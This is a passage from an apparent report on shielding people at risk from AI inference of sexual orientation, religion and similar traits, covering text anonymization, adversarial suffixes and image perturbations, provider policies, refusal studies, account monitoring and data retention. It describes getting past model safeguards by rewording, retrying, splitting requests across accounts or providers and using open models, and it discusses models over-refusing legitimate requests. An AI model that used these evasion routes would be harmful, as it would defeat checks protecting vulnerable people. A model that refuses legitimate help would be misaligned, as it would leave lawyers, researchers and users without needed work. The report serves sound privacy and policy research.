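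The 41.6% accuracy overstates how much the text still reveals, since an attacker who knows nothing will guess a person's sex correctly about half the time. Some of the remaining accuracy came from the topic. After the rewriter removed every mention of the author's sex from a comment about lipstick shades, GPT-4 still guessed correctly that she was a woman. After three rounds, GPT-4 could infer the city in only 1.3% of cases but the country in 46%, and the country may be enough for the police to know that an author is within their reach.

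Fifty people also rated 200 anonymized texts, half from Azure and half from GPT-4, without knowing at first what the originals said. The scores run from 0 to 1.

| | Azure | GPT-4, one round | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Keeps the meaning | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Usable in place of the original | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

Each round protects the author better and leaves the text readable, but removes some of its meaning. Yang, Zhu and Gurevych (2025) try to limit this loss in *Robust Utility-Preserving Text Anonymization Based on Large Language Models* by adding a second evaluator that scores how useful the text remains. Grötzner and Tippe, in *Operationalizing the Motivated Intruder*, found that strong privacy and a useful answer were incompatible for technical questions that depended on exact details, such as a company's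 own error codes. A man asking a chatbot how to claim asylum has the same problem, because he won't get useful advice without saying why he is in danger.

The method also depends on which attributes it is told to look for. When Krčo and colleagues listed all 15 facts and identifiers that their texts might contain, only 2% of people could still be re-identified from plainly stated facts, compared with 44% when the list had a random five of the 15. A user who wants to hide their sexual orientation or religion therefore has to list it. Staab and colleagues did not test either attribute, and they name sexual preferences as a subject for later work.

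Giving this information to a company's software may be dangerous, so a person at risk would be safer running the model on their own computer. Staab and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, came close to GPT-4, and that every local model they tried beat Azure. But a model that large needs expensive hardware, and *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) warns that repeated rewriting by smaller local models can ruin the text. Grötzner and Tippe also found that models with fewer than 20 billion parameters could not yet do the reasoning their anonymizer needed.

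Rewriting by hand is free and doesn't require sending the text to anyone, but most people do it badly. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) asked 240 Americans to rewrite short texts so that a model could no longer infer a particular attribute. They succeeded 28% of the time, compared with 50% for ChatGPT given a simple prompt. Before they were told which attribute to hide, participants identified it only slightly more often than chance.

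Participants paraphrased most often, but this was the least effective tactic. One changed "driving them around" to "gave them rides", and the model still inferred that the author drove a taxi. Making a detail vaguer or more general worked better. ChatGPT changed the ghost of Munich's Residenz to that of "a famous palace" but kept the executed monarch and the ornate halls, so the model still inferred Munich. When a participant wrote only of a "local ghost story spot" and an executed man, the model did not infer Munich.

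### Text that stops a model from answering

An attacker can still analyse a rewritten text and guess the writer's attributes. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines more precise rewriting with an addition to the text meant to make the model refuse to guess.

In TRACE, the rewriting part, a small open model reads the text together with a question about the attribute. TRACE lists the words that receive the most attention in the model just before it answers. Another model explains, step by step, how an attacker could infer the attribute. The rewriter then changes the passages that the list and the explanation point to.

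TRACE works against closed models such as GPT-4o and Gemini because it only changes the text. When GPT-3.5 rewrote one set of invented comments, GPT-4o's inference accuracy fell from 71% to 39% with the method of Staab and colleagues, and to 28% with TRACE. When GPT-4o did the rewriting, the older method did slightly better, cutting accuracy to 26% compared with 27% for TRACE. On a second set of comments, TRACE did clearly better with either rewriter.

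RPS, the part that blocks inference, keeps the author's words unchanged and adds a suffix. A program starts with a hand-written phrase, swaps a few tokens (words or pieces of words) at random, and keeps the change if it makes the model more likely to begin its answer with "I". Once that works, the program searches in the same way for a suffix that makes the next word "cannot" or "apologize". The search requires the probabilities that the model assigns to its next words, which users of open models can read directly. Yan and colleagues therefore did not apply RPS to the closed models.

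On four open models, TRACE and the suffix together cut accuracy from 41–57% to below 5%. If the attacker guesses at random whenever the model refuses, the attack succeeds 13–16% of the time. Suffixes also worked across models to some extent. One optimised on three Llama models reduced the accuracy of a small, newer Llama from 33% to 7%.

An attacker can easily delete the suffix before running the model. The random search also tends to produce odd strings of words that a human reader would notice, and police who knew about the technique could search a forum for them. In a country where few people have reason to hide, a post that makes a model refuse could draw attention to its author.

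### Hiding an attribute or planting a false one

The suffix does not stop some models from guessing. Qwen2.5, an open Chinese model, began with a refusal and then guessed anyway. For such models, Yan and colleagues search for a suffix that leads to a particular wrong answer, such as "male" for a woman. This reduced Qwen2.5's accuracy from 58% to 10%. IncogniText, a rewriting method, also plants false attributes.

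A defence can lower an attacker's accuracy by causing wrong inferences or by preventing inference. Paudel, Mandal and colleagues argue in *Sanitization or Deception?* (2026) that only preventing inference counts as privacy, and that a defence has to reduce the attacker's confidence as well as accuracy. If a rewriter hides a man's sex by replacing a male emoji with a female one, the attacker's model may become sure that he is a woman.

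They measure the two effects separately. Let b be the share of the most common answer among people who discuss the same topic, which is the best an attacker can do from the topic alone. For a single topic, the measures are:

objective leakage = log₂(accuracy / b)

confidence boost = log₂(average confidence / b)

Suppose half of the people who discuss a topic are men, so b is 0.5, and a model infers the author's sex with 90% accuracy and 90% confidence. Leakage and the confidence boost are then both 0.85. If rewriting the text hides the attribute, accuracy and confidence fall to 50%, and both measures fall to zero. If the rewriting deceives the model, accuracy might fall to 10% while confidence stays at 90%. The confidence boost is then still 0.85, even though leakage drops to −2.3, which would look excellent on its own.

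Paudel and colleagues had three models rewrite invented Reddit conversations and used Llama 3.3 as the attacker, which tried to infer personal attributes from the text. Instructing the rewriters to hide an attribute lowered both the attacker's accuracy and its confidence. Instructing them to mislead the attacker lowered accuracy further, but when Llama 3.3 or GPT-4.1 did the rewriting, the attacker mostly stayed as confident as before. Rewriters instructed to hide an attribute also sometimes misled the attacker by accident.

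The harms they discuss are unsuitable advertisements and unfair hiring. A gay man in a hostile country might be glad if the police were confident that he was straight. But if his posts reveal nothing about his orientation, he gains little from adding a false signal, because a model will then predict from the base rate, and most men are straight.

A false signal can also expose an author to a different danger. Suppose a rewriter hides an author's loss of faith by adding a remark about going to church. If he has a Muslim name and lives where apostasy is a crime, he now looks like a convert to Christianity. If a rewriter hides that a man is gay by inventing a wife, that could count against him years later, when he applies for asylum and has to convince an official that he is gay.

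False details may put someone else in danger. If the rewriter describes a teacher in the capital as a pharmacist in a small town, but leaves a hint that he is gay, the police may look for a gay pharmacist there. The town may have only one pharmacist, and he may never have heard of the forum.

### Photographs and behavioural data

The usual equivalent for a photograph is a perturbation, a change to the pixels too small for people to notice but large enough to alter a model's answer. In *Who Can See Through You?*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025) show a model the photograph with private questions. They calculate which small change to each pixel would make an answer such as "Unknown" more likely, shift all the pixels slightly in that direction, and repeat, keeping the total change below a limit. The calculation also favours changes that keep the model answering harmless questions, so that a website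 can still tag the picture.

In a test on 522 photographs, three open models answered between 77% and 94% of the private questions before the perturbation. Afterward they answered 14% to 25% of them, and still answered about nine in ten harmless questions. With an older method that masks or replaces parts of the picture, the models answered 61% to 70% of the private questions. These figures count all answers, right or wrong.

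Other recent methods vary the idea. *VIP* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) hides only a chosen part of the picture, which could be the rainbow sticker on a bar door, and reports reducing detection by up to 98% on three open models. *Answer It or Not?* (2026) adapts the effect to the question the model receives. *Leave My Images Alone* (2026) hides an instruction in the image not to analyse it, much like the suffix for text.

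All of these methods share a weakness: the owner must choose the perturbation before publishing, while the attacker can choose the model afterwards. Fan and colleagues calculated their changes from the internals of the model they wanted to block, and the three models they used date from 2023. A later model processes pixels differently, so a pattern designed for an older one may not affect it. *Imperceptible and Reversible Adversarial Examples against Vision-Language Models for Privacy Protection* (2026) reports protection across several models and prompts, which helps against an attacker's current options, but nobody can test a picture against a model that does not exist yet. An attacker can also shrink the picture, compress it or have an image generator redraw it, any of which may remove the pattern. The changes also do not hide the bar from a police officer who looks at the photograph.

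People can apply the same idea to behavioural data by adding misleading records, as AttriGuard, an earlier defence, does using adversarial machine learning. For example, a man may have liked five pages that are each twice as popular with gay men as with other men. If the Likes are independent, he could cancel their effect by liking five pages that are half as popular with gay men. But if many gay men do this, the added pages will stop being less popular with gay men, and a classifier trained on newer data will no longer use them as evidence that someone is straight. Movements are even harder to disguise, because he would have to send his phone somewhere else.

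### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy protects people whose records go into a statistic or a trained model. The holder adds random noise to the result, so that it changes little if one person's record is removed. Formally, let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one person's record. A procedure M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

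A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee. At ε = 0.1, one person's record can make any result at most about 11% more likely. At ε = 5, it can make a result up to about 148 times as likely.

Suppose a streaming company surveys 100,000 men who watch a certain drama, and 60,000 of them say they are gay. The company adds noise of around ten and publishes 60,007. Removing one man changes the true count by at most one, and the noise hides this, so nobody can tell from the figure how any particular man answered. But anyone who finds out that a man watches the drama can now estimate about a 60% chance that he is gay, even if he never took part in the survey.

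The differential privacy guarantee still holds here because it covers what a man's own record reveals about him, while the inference relies on what thousands of other men said. A useful statistic has to preserve patterns in such answers. Chew and colleagues relied on this when they replaced confidential Malaysian census records with differentially private synthetic ones, at ε = 5. The new records kept enough of the links between race, occupation and state for the researchers to estimate how easily someone could be identified from them.

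Some tools apply a looser form of differential privacy to a single text by randomly swapping words for similar ones. When Krčo and colleagues tested one of these tools, TEM, 31% of people remained re-identifiable from implied facts, compared with 32% when the text was left unaltered. Grötzner and Tippe object that these swaps also damage the meaning, and can make computer code unusable by changing variable names.

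### Old posts, friends and better models

Even a perfect rewriting tool would protect only what its user has yet to publish. The Reddit comments in the 2023 study were at least seven years old when GPT-4 processed them, and the researchers took them from a public archive. An author who edited a comment on Reddit would not have changed existing copies, and removing those is up to whoever holds them.

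Friends and relatives can also reveal what a user has removed. The film fan may take Daniel out of all his posts, but a cousin could still comment "Happy anniversary, you two!" under one of them.

Staab and colleagues are fairly hopeful about better models, because the same progress helps the defence. In a family of models from 4 to 72 billion parameters, each larger model anonymized text better than the smaller ones. This is a good argument when the rewriting and the attack happen at about the same time, but it doesn't apply to a post that its author rewrote in 2024 until GPT-4 could no longer infer the author's attributes, and that the police run through a 2026 model. Staab and colleagues accept that their method offers no guarantee against a stronger attacker or one with more background knowledge.

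Writing this way also burdens the writer. Because the topic alone can reveal an attribute, full protection may mean not writing about lipstick, or not joining the forum where other gay men talk about films. The cues a model detects are often the ones people in hiding use to recognise each other, so a tool that hides them from the police also hides them from possible friends. If only people in danger used the tool, the rewritten style could itself become a proxy for the attribute. They would be safer if many people with nothing to hide ran their posts through the same software.

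## Refusals and account bans by AI providers

Altering posts leaves the work to the people in danger. A provider, the company that runs a model and sells access to it, can instead try to keep the model from guessing. It has five ways to do this, which take effect in roughly this order:

1. It forbids the use in its terms. This stops nobody by itself, but gives the provider grounds to act later.
2. It trains the model to refuse, by showing it requests that it should decline and rewarding it for declining them.
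3. It filters inputs and outputs. A separate and usually smaller model checks the request before the main model answers, and the answer before the user sees it.
4. It watches the whole account for patterns that no single request shows, such as ten thousand surnames in one evening.
5. It warns the user, limits the account or closes it.

Refusals and filters can prevent an answer, but monitoring and bans usually come after the user has received some answers. A user who loses an account still has those answers.

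### What the rules forbid

Four large providers differ in what they forbid. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026 and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) on 20 November. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is nearly two years old. Meta spreads its rules over several documents.

| Provider | Inferring sensitive attributes | Surveillance and policing | Exceptions |
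|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Forbidden, whatever the data | Police and intelligence agencies need approval | Case by case |
| Anthropic | Forbidden from biometric data | No tracking without consent, no help in deciding whom to investigate or arrest | Journalism, aggregated analysis, consent, special government contracts |
| Google | No rule that names it | No tracking or monitoring without consent | Education, science, art, substantial public benefit |
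| Meta | Forbidden from biometric data, according to a newsletter | No predictive policing, according to the same newsletter | For Llama, researchers and government agencies can ask |

OpenAI's rule is the broadest. It forbids classifying people by their "social behavior, personal traits, or biometric data" and gives "inferring sensitive attributes" as an example, so it covers a guess from film reviews as well as one from a face. The Anthropic clause that names religious beliefs and sexual orientation applies only to biometric data (measurements of the body, such as a facial image), so it doesn't cover guesses from a surname or a forum post.

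Other Anthropic rules fill much of this gap. They forbid monitoring a person's online activities or associations without consent, and unmasking pseudonymous authors to surveil or harm them. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* also gives examples of prohibited agent use, including collecting personal information to "create profiles based on individuals' protected attributes". But the exemption for journalism shows that the line is hard to draw. Anthropic exempts journalism only if nobody uses it for a forbidden purpose. The Pillar's reporters were doing journalism when they identified a priest from pseudonymous phone records, but the exemption would depend on whether exposing him counted as harm.

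Google forbids using personal data or biometrics "without legally-required consent". This protects people only where the law requires consent, and a government that persecutes a minority can pass a law that removes the requirement.

Meta's *Acceptable Use Policy* for Llama 3 forbids using the model to violate the law or other people's rights. The terms of Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, used to forbid inferring religion or sexual orientation from biometric data. Meta removed this and five other bans from the global version of those terms in 2026, according to Somantix Ledger's *Meta Adjusts Global AI Terms*. The newsletter's next issue, *Smaller Changes*, reported that Meta had added six bans from the EU's AI Act to its global acceptable use policy, apparently the same six.

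Three of the four providers may make exceptions for governments. OpenAI can approve police and intelligence uses but rules out "mass domestic surveillance", which does not cover surveillance of people abroad. Anthropic can agree to different restrictions with a government customer if it judges the safeguards adequate, and Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* invites government agencies to contact the company about uses of Llama that its policy prohibits. A ministry that hunts apostates is unlikely to apply and would probably be refused, but a company that approves a friendly government cannot know who will run that government in ten years.

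Usage terms do affect customers who buy openly. American law enforcement agencies felt stifled by Anthropic's limits on surveillance, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America*, which cites Semafor.

### Refusing to judge a face

Datta and colleagues measured how two image models, OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini and Google's gemini-2.5-flash-image, handle requests about sexual orientation and appearance. They ran the tests between December 2025 and January 2026, almost entirely on AI-generated faces to avoid labeling real people.

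Researchers first showed models from Google and OpenAI 150 pictures and asked whether the person in each was gay or straight. Both models consistently refused. When the researchers showed two people and asked which was more likely to be gay, Google's model refused 92% of the time and OpenAI's 91%. Even a refusal could hint at an answer. In one, the model wrote that it was impossible to determine orientation from a photograph, then added that the second picture "exhibits some features often associated with the LGBTQ community".

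The researchers then asked the models to change 1,002 faces, making eight requests per face for the person to look gay or straight and Hispanic, Asian, Black or white. OpenAI's model refused 17% to 30% of these requests, depending on which collection the face came from, and Google's refused five out of about 8,000. On 100 real photographs, OpenAI's model refused 21% of requests and Google's refused 3%.

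These rates cover requests that the model still refused after five tries. Google's model nearly always responded the same way to identical requests, but OpenAI's sometimes refused a request and then carried out the same one, so a user who is refused may only need to try again. OpenAI's model also refused more often when the request contained "gay" than when it contained "straight".

Refusals also depended on wording. In a related test, the researchers asked for faces that looked as if the person had a criminal record. OpenAI's model refused 79% of the first such requests for a Black person, compared with 17% of requests for a Black person without a record. After the researchers reworded the request to rule out mugshot-style pictures, both models complied more than 97% of the time.

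The models that refused to judge orientation still associated being gay with a certain appearance. Classifiers distinguished the "gay" pictures from the "straight" ones about as well after the researchers cropped them to the face (85%) as before (83% to 88%). Accuracy dropped to 72% among pictures with fairly neutral expressions, so part of the difference lay in the mouth, which OpenAI's model drew wider and more open in the "gay" pictures. When the models wrote short character sketches of the people in the altered pictures, without being told how the pictures had been altered, they gave the "gay" faces more jobs in fashion and theatre and the "straight" faces more jobs in sports such as soccer.

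Training the models to decline direct questions about sexual orientation therefore did not remove their stereotypes, which affect how they describe and draw faces.

These results do not measure whether a model can recognise a gay man. If an illustrator draws every Frenchman in a beret, a child can sort the drawings by nationality almost perfectly, but would find very few real French people by looking for berets. The study does suggest that if a model answered, it would err by flagging men who look like its drawings, whether or not they were gay.

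### Requests that look like ordinary work

A request to say whether someone in a photograph is gay is easy to recognise. Requests to profile people from text are harder to refuse, because very different people can make the same request. For example, a lender's auditor, a marketing agency and a religious police force could all upload a table of names and ask for each person's most likely religion.

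Accuracy figures give a rough ceiling on how often a model refuses, since it can't be right about a case it declines. Gemini 3 Flash was right about 84% of Dasanaike's Florida voters, so it refused to classify at most 16% of them. The ceiling is 3% for Armenian Orthodox voters in Lebanon. Google's image model, by contrast, refused every direct question about orientation. A table of names evidently did not trigger the refusals that a face did, but the two results differ in model, attribute and kind of data, so they don't show which of these made the difference.

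AI providers draw the line between marketing and profiling differently. OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions* prohibit assessing which voter should receive which campaign message, and repeat the ban on inferring sensitive attributes. Anthropic used to forbid campaign targeting based on individual profiles but dropped that rule in November 2026, according to *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026). A campaign that sends different leaflets to Christians and Muslims must guess each voter's religion, as must someone compiling a register of people by religion.

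Filters have a similar difficulty. The answer may be a single word such as "Shia", which is harmless in almost any other conversation, so a filter has to classify it together with the question. Even together, the question and answer don't indicate what the user will do with the table.

A user can also divide the work so that each request looks innocent. The user might ask for a translation of a post, then for the places it mentions, then for what people do at those places. No answer names a sensitive attribute, but a person or a simple program can combine the answers to infer one. A model that refused every such step would be useless for translation and travel advice.

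### Watching accounts

Monitoring can help providers detect divided requests, because they can see the parts together. Anthropic has a team that detects and monitors breaches of its rules. According to the help page for Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google combines automated systems with human review, notifies users of confirmed violations, and may restrict access to a product or a whole Google account after repeated violations. OpenAI and Google both let users appeal. OpenAI caught the request for a Uyghur travel-warning model through its threat investigations, which suggests that monitoring can find state users who describe their purpose openly, although those who don't are harder to find.

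Under its new policy, Anthropic acts if it suspects a violation, whereas it used to act if it "learned" of one, as Rijo points out. It also added warnings and limits as milder steps. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) attributes part of the revision to new patterns of misuse, including surveillance, that the company saw over the past year.

Monitoring accounts for this misuse has the same base-rate problem as the classifiers it is meant to stop. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, 200 of which belong to people trying to identify members of a minority in order to persecute them, and its monitoring flags 95% of those accounts and 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 190 persecutors and about 1,000 other users, so about five in six flagged accounts would belong to innocent people. People who study discrimination or help refugees would be heavily overrepresented among them, because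 they use many of the same words as persecutors. Warning flagged users first, or having a person review each case, does much less damage than an automatic ban.

Monitoring also requires the provider to keep and examine what people write. Under the terms of Meta's service for developers, customers instruct the company to retain their content as needed to detect violations, according to a copy published by ConductAtlas. These records could expose a gay man who has told only a chatbot that he is gay, because someone could steal them or a court could order the company to hand them over.

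A user banned by one provider can switch to another. Anthropic prohibits banned users from returning under a different account and prohibits coordinated misuse across accounts, but it can enforce these rules only among its own customers. If a user splits the work among several companies, each company sees only part of the activity.

### Models beyond the provider's reach

These safeguards assume that a provider runs the model. Anyone can download an open model and run it on their own machine, where the developer cannot filter requests, monitor accounts or ban users. The terms of use still formally apply, but in practice only the refusal training remains, and a person with technical skill can weaken it by training the model further.

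Some models refuse little to begin with. Datta and colleagues gave Alibaba's open model Qwen the same image requests as the two American models, and it refused none of them. Its "gay" and "straight" pictures were as easy to tell apart as theirs. The test covered only requests to change a face, so Qwen might still refuse to judge someone's sexual orientation from one.

People can also use a provider's model to help build a replacement for it, as Dasanaike did with Gemini. This took 1,200 answers, which would hardly stand out in a busy account. Anthropic forbids training any model on Claude's answers without permission. But OpenAI's ban covers models meant as alternatives to its own, and a program that only sorts surnames by sect might not count as one.

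Refusals and bans hinder a determined state least, because a state with its own engineers and data doesn't need an AI provider's model. Chinese companies built their Uyghur detectors without an American chatbot, and a government can label a few thousand faces or names by hand. Refusals and bans matter more against people with little skill or money, such as a blackmailer, a suspicious relative or a provincial police officer with a phone, who would otherwise get an answer in seconds. The killings in Bamako show that such people can be as dangerous as a ministry. But refusals and bans do little to hinder even them once anyone can install an app with a capable open model.

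### The cost of refusing too much

Some people at risk need a model to make the inferences that a cautious provider would block. Adversarial anonymization depends on these inferences to find the details in a text that need changing. For example, a film fan who asks whether his review makes him sound gay is requesting an inference about sexual orientation. If the model refuses, he has to post the review without knowing.

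An asylum lawyer may have to show that the police in a client's country would take him to be gay, whether or not he is. She might ask a model how officers there would interpret his messages and photographs. Anthropic allows analysis that the person has agreed to, but the model cannot verify the client's consent. A persecutor could also claim to have consent, so accepting every such claim would provide no protection, but rejecting them all would prevent the lawyer from getting help.

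Researchers who study discrimination also need to infer attributes, for example by estimating applicants' race to check whether a lender discriminates. Anthropic exempts aggregated or anonymised analysis, and Google can make exceptions for science. OpenAI lists no general exception for research into people's attributes, though it can approve particular partners. It also forbids "unsolicited safety testing". Read literally, that could cover an audit like the one by Datta and colleagues, from which outsiders learned that OpenAI's model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes carries out the same one.

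Refusals may do the most harm to people who want to talk about themselves. A filter that treats the word "gay" as a warning sign will stop worried teenagers more often than police, because far more teenagers ask. The higher refusal rate for "gay" than for "straight" pictures suggests this, although it comes from image editing, not conversation. In a country where asking a friend is dangerous, a chatbot may be the only place to ask, and a refusal can seem to confirm that the subject is shameful.

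Providers could reduce these harms by distinguishing questions about the user from questions about a named stranger, and requests about one person from requests about thousands. Users could lie to get around either distinction, but someone screening ten thousand people would have to pose as each of them separately. Providers could also loosen safeguards for verified users. Anthropic lets users in cybersecurity and the life sciences apply for this, but names no such programme for legal aid or civil rights work. Such a programme would help established organisations most. A lawyer working alone in Dakar might have trouble proving who she is, and might not want to be on a list of people who help gay clients.

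## Collecting less and deleting records

Deleting a record, or never collecting it, prevents even a model that never refuses from inferring anything from it. A strict test for keeping a record is to ask what the worst person who might later hold it could do with it, because whoever collects data rarely chooses who inherits it. An invading army can seize a database, and a bankrupt company can sell one. People usually apply a weaker test, asking what the record is for and whether its holder is trustworthy. The Dutch population register would have passed that test in 1938, two years before the German invasion.

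This test is more useful when applied to one field at a time. Taken literally, it would rule out payrolls and medical files, since a cruel enough successor could misuse almost any list of names. The questions for each field are whether the service would fail without it and how much more dangerous it makes the file. To pay a soldier, for example, an army needs his bank details but not his religion.

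### Leaving less to find

A clinic that tests men for HIV in a country that imprisons gay men can avoid recording some information. To get a patient's partners tested, it can give him cards to pass on to them instead of recording their names. The health ministry needs to know how many men tested positive, so the clinic can send a total. Totals for small areas are still risky, because a report of one positive test in a village may be enough to identify the man.

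An app can often do its work on the user's phone. A prayer app needs the phone's position to calculate when the sun sets, but doesn't have to send that position anywhere. To get users' locations, police would then have to seize phones one at a time, which takes far more officers than sending one order to a company.

The clinic can also keep names in one file and results in another, and have a partner organisation abroad hold the key that links them. This works well for blood tests but badly for free text, which can itself identify the author. After their agent identified people from pseudonymous profiles, Lermen and colleagues concluded that the "practical obscurity" protecting pseudonymous writers no longer holds.

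Deleting records sooner limits how many anyone can seize at once. If the clinic sees 500 new men a month, it holds 1,500 files if it deletes each one after three months, but 60,000 after ten years if it never deletes any.

Staff need to rehearse emergency deletion so that they know who can order it and where the backups are. The 1943 attack on the Amsterdam registry, for example, left the copies in The Hague untouched. Encryption makes deletion easier, since destroying the only key makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including forgotten ones.

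### Afghanistan

When the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, they inherited a state that foreign donors had equipped with large databases. *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans* (Human Rights Watch, March 2022) covers six of them.

| System | What it held | Taliban access |
|---|---|---|
| National identity card (e-Tazkira) | Fingerprints, iris scan, photograph, ethnicity, tribe, religion, profession | Still in use under Taliban rule |
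| US military biometric system | Biometrics of at least 2.5 million people in Afghanistan | Partial, through captured handheld scanners |
| Afghan police biometric system | Biometrics of soldiers and police | Unknown |
| Army and police payroll (APPS) | Addresses, relatives, ethnicity, religion, two character witnesses | Disputed |
| Supreme Court payroll | Judges' biometrics, addresses, number plates | Judges believe so |
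| Intelligence service payroll | Similar details about its staff | Reported, not verified |

The army and police payroll held more information than it needed to pay people. It contained about half a million records, according to Biometric Update, and nobody deleted the details gathered since a recruit enlisted. Few of the details about relatives and witnesses helped to pay a soldier, but most would help a successor government find his family. Some of the biometrics did have a legitimate purpose, such as the scans of 420,000 government employees that, according to PBS, officials took to prevent fraud.

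Accounts conflict over who now holds the payroll. A UN employee told Human Rights Watch that the Taliban had "unfettered access to every government system". But ministry technicians told a former government adviser that they lost access a week before Kabul fell, and that they believed the US government had removed the servers. If they were right, the servers were removed before the Taliban could seize them.

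The US military's handheld scanners were less secure. The older model stored much of its data on an internal drive. The newer one stored less, but still held the profiles of local people who worked for US projects, who were among those most at risk. Storing data on a device protects people only if the device is their own, and these scanners belonged to the military.

There is good evidence that the Taliban have tried to use such tools. A former commander said that they detained him for 12 days in November 2021, scanned his irises and took his fingerprints, and told him they would kill him if the results confirmed he had been in the military. The scanner found no match, and they let him go. Judges also said that a colleague was arrested at a passport office after his fingerprints reportedly identified him, but they knew of this only from messages in a Telegram group.

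Human Rights Watch documented the killing or disappearance of 47 former members of the security forces in the first eleven weeks after the Taliban took power in 2021, but did not show that a database led the killers to any of them. Neighbours who knew they had served could also have identified them. Local journalists reported that in 2016 and 2017 Taliban fighters stopped buses, used biometric scanners to identify members of the security forces, and killed them. According to Privacy International's *Afghanistan*, it is unclear where the scanners' data came from.

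A systematic search of the databases by ethnicity or religion is so far only a fear. None of the cases Human Rights Watch describes depended on those fields. But the identity register records both ethnicity and religion, and McConvey (2026) reports in *Afghanistan issues 18.3M digital IDs as returnees face documentation barriers* that the register has kept growing.

Some Afghans had applied the worst-holder test themselves. One deputy commander registered for his identity card as a farmer, and five judges omitted their profession. But hiding a profession offers little protection if another database links it to the same fingerprints.

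### The Rohingya lists

In 2018 the UN's refugee agency (UNHCR) and the government of Bangladesh jointly registered Rohingya refugees who had fled Myanmar. They recorded each family's place of origin and relatives abroad, and took photographs, fingerprints and iris scans. In return, refugees received a card that they needed to get food and medical care.

By early 2021, Bangladesh had sent Myanmar at least 830,000 names, with biometric and other data, so that Myanmar could decide who was eligible to return, according to Human Rights Watch (2021). Part of this data came from the joint registration. The country that had given the refugees shelter thus used an official procedure to send their data to the government they had most reason to fear. Myanmar cleared about 42,000 people for return.

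Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 refugees, and 23 said nobody had asked whether their data could be shared with Myanmar. The other man was asked but felt unable to refuse because he needed the card. One of the 23 learned from his receipt that someone had ticked "yes" for him. The receipt was in English, which only three of the 24 could read. UNHCR denied any wrongdoing and said it had explained the purpose and obtained consent.

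The documented harm is that people became afraid and fled within the camps. All 21 interviewees on the list of people cleared for return went into hiding. One man feared arrest if he returned, because his name was also on a Myanmar list of suspected militants. By June 2021 Bangladesh had not forced anyone in the camps to go back, and UNHCR said it had found no harm from the data sharing.

An emergency deletion plan would not have helped, since the holder sent the data on purpose. Keeping one file for food and medical care and a separate one for repatriation, which refugees could decline to join, might have helped. But deleting everything would also have hurt the Rohingya. Myanmar effectively denies them citizenship and most lack papers proving where they come from, so UNHCR argued that the registration supported their right to go home.

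### Chat histories and memories

Companies that store chatbot conversations hold the material for a register of gay men or apostates, even though nobody set out to build one. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) analysed 179,057 ChatGPT conversations from Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and found health information in 21% of them.

Many chatbots also keep short notes about the user, called memories, and consult them in later conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 such notes from ChatGPT accounts. Users had asked for only 4% of them, though this may be an undercount because the researchers identified requests by words such as "remember" and "save". About 7% of the notes contained special category data, most often about health, and 54% of the 65 participants with notes had at least one such note. These figures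 are rough because the notes were labelled by GPT-4o, which agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time. OpenAI's documentation says the system should not store sensitive information unless the user asks.

A chatbot's memory can also make a passing remark permanent. Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT turned temporary symptoms into lasting diagnoses. Similarly, one anxious question about a male friend could become a lasting note that the user is gay, and such notes are much quicker to search than years of conversation.

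Dash and colleagues built a tool that rewords a question before the user sends it. More than 94% of the reworded questions no longer tied the sensitive information to the user. *What to Remember, What to Reveal* (2026) instead proposes controlling how an assistant stores and retrieves sensitive details, because removing them all would make the memory less useful.

OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* sets out the current rules. A normal chat stays until the user deletes it. OpenAI then schedules the chat for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless the company has already de-identified it or must keep it for security or legal reasons. OpenAI may keep temporary chats for up to 30 days and says they create no memories.

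In 2025, the court in a copyright case involving the New York Times overrode this schedule by ordering OpenAI to preserve even chats that users had deleted. The duty ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) says the company still holds some data from April to September. The order did not affect business customers with a zero-retention agreement, because OpenAI had never stored their prompts.

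On 5 January 2026 the court upheld orders for OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified chats, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. OpenAI complied. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says the newspaper had first demanded 1.4 billion. In March a judge ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The newspapers want evidence about copyright rather than personal traits such as religion, and OpenAI says it tightly controls access. But de-identified text still contains clues about users. Zaman and Garimella showed that a model could infer users' country and gender from redacted histories.

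Deleting records after a dispute has begun can also cause legal trouble. The news organisations have asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting chat logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. A company is safer if it already has a short retention period before any dispute begins.

Courts can also order the release of an individual's chats. In December 2026, a US federal judge ordered OpenAI to disclose ChatGPT records linked to a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, with most redactions removed (The News International, *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits*, 2026).

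Governments now ask for chats more often, though the numbers are still very small for services of this size. OpenAI received 13 requests for content in the second half of 2024 and 75 in the second half of 2025, of which it answered 62. In the first half of 2026 it received 146, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. Anthropic received two in the second half of 2025.

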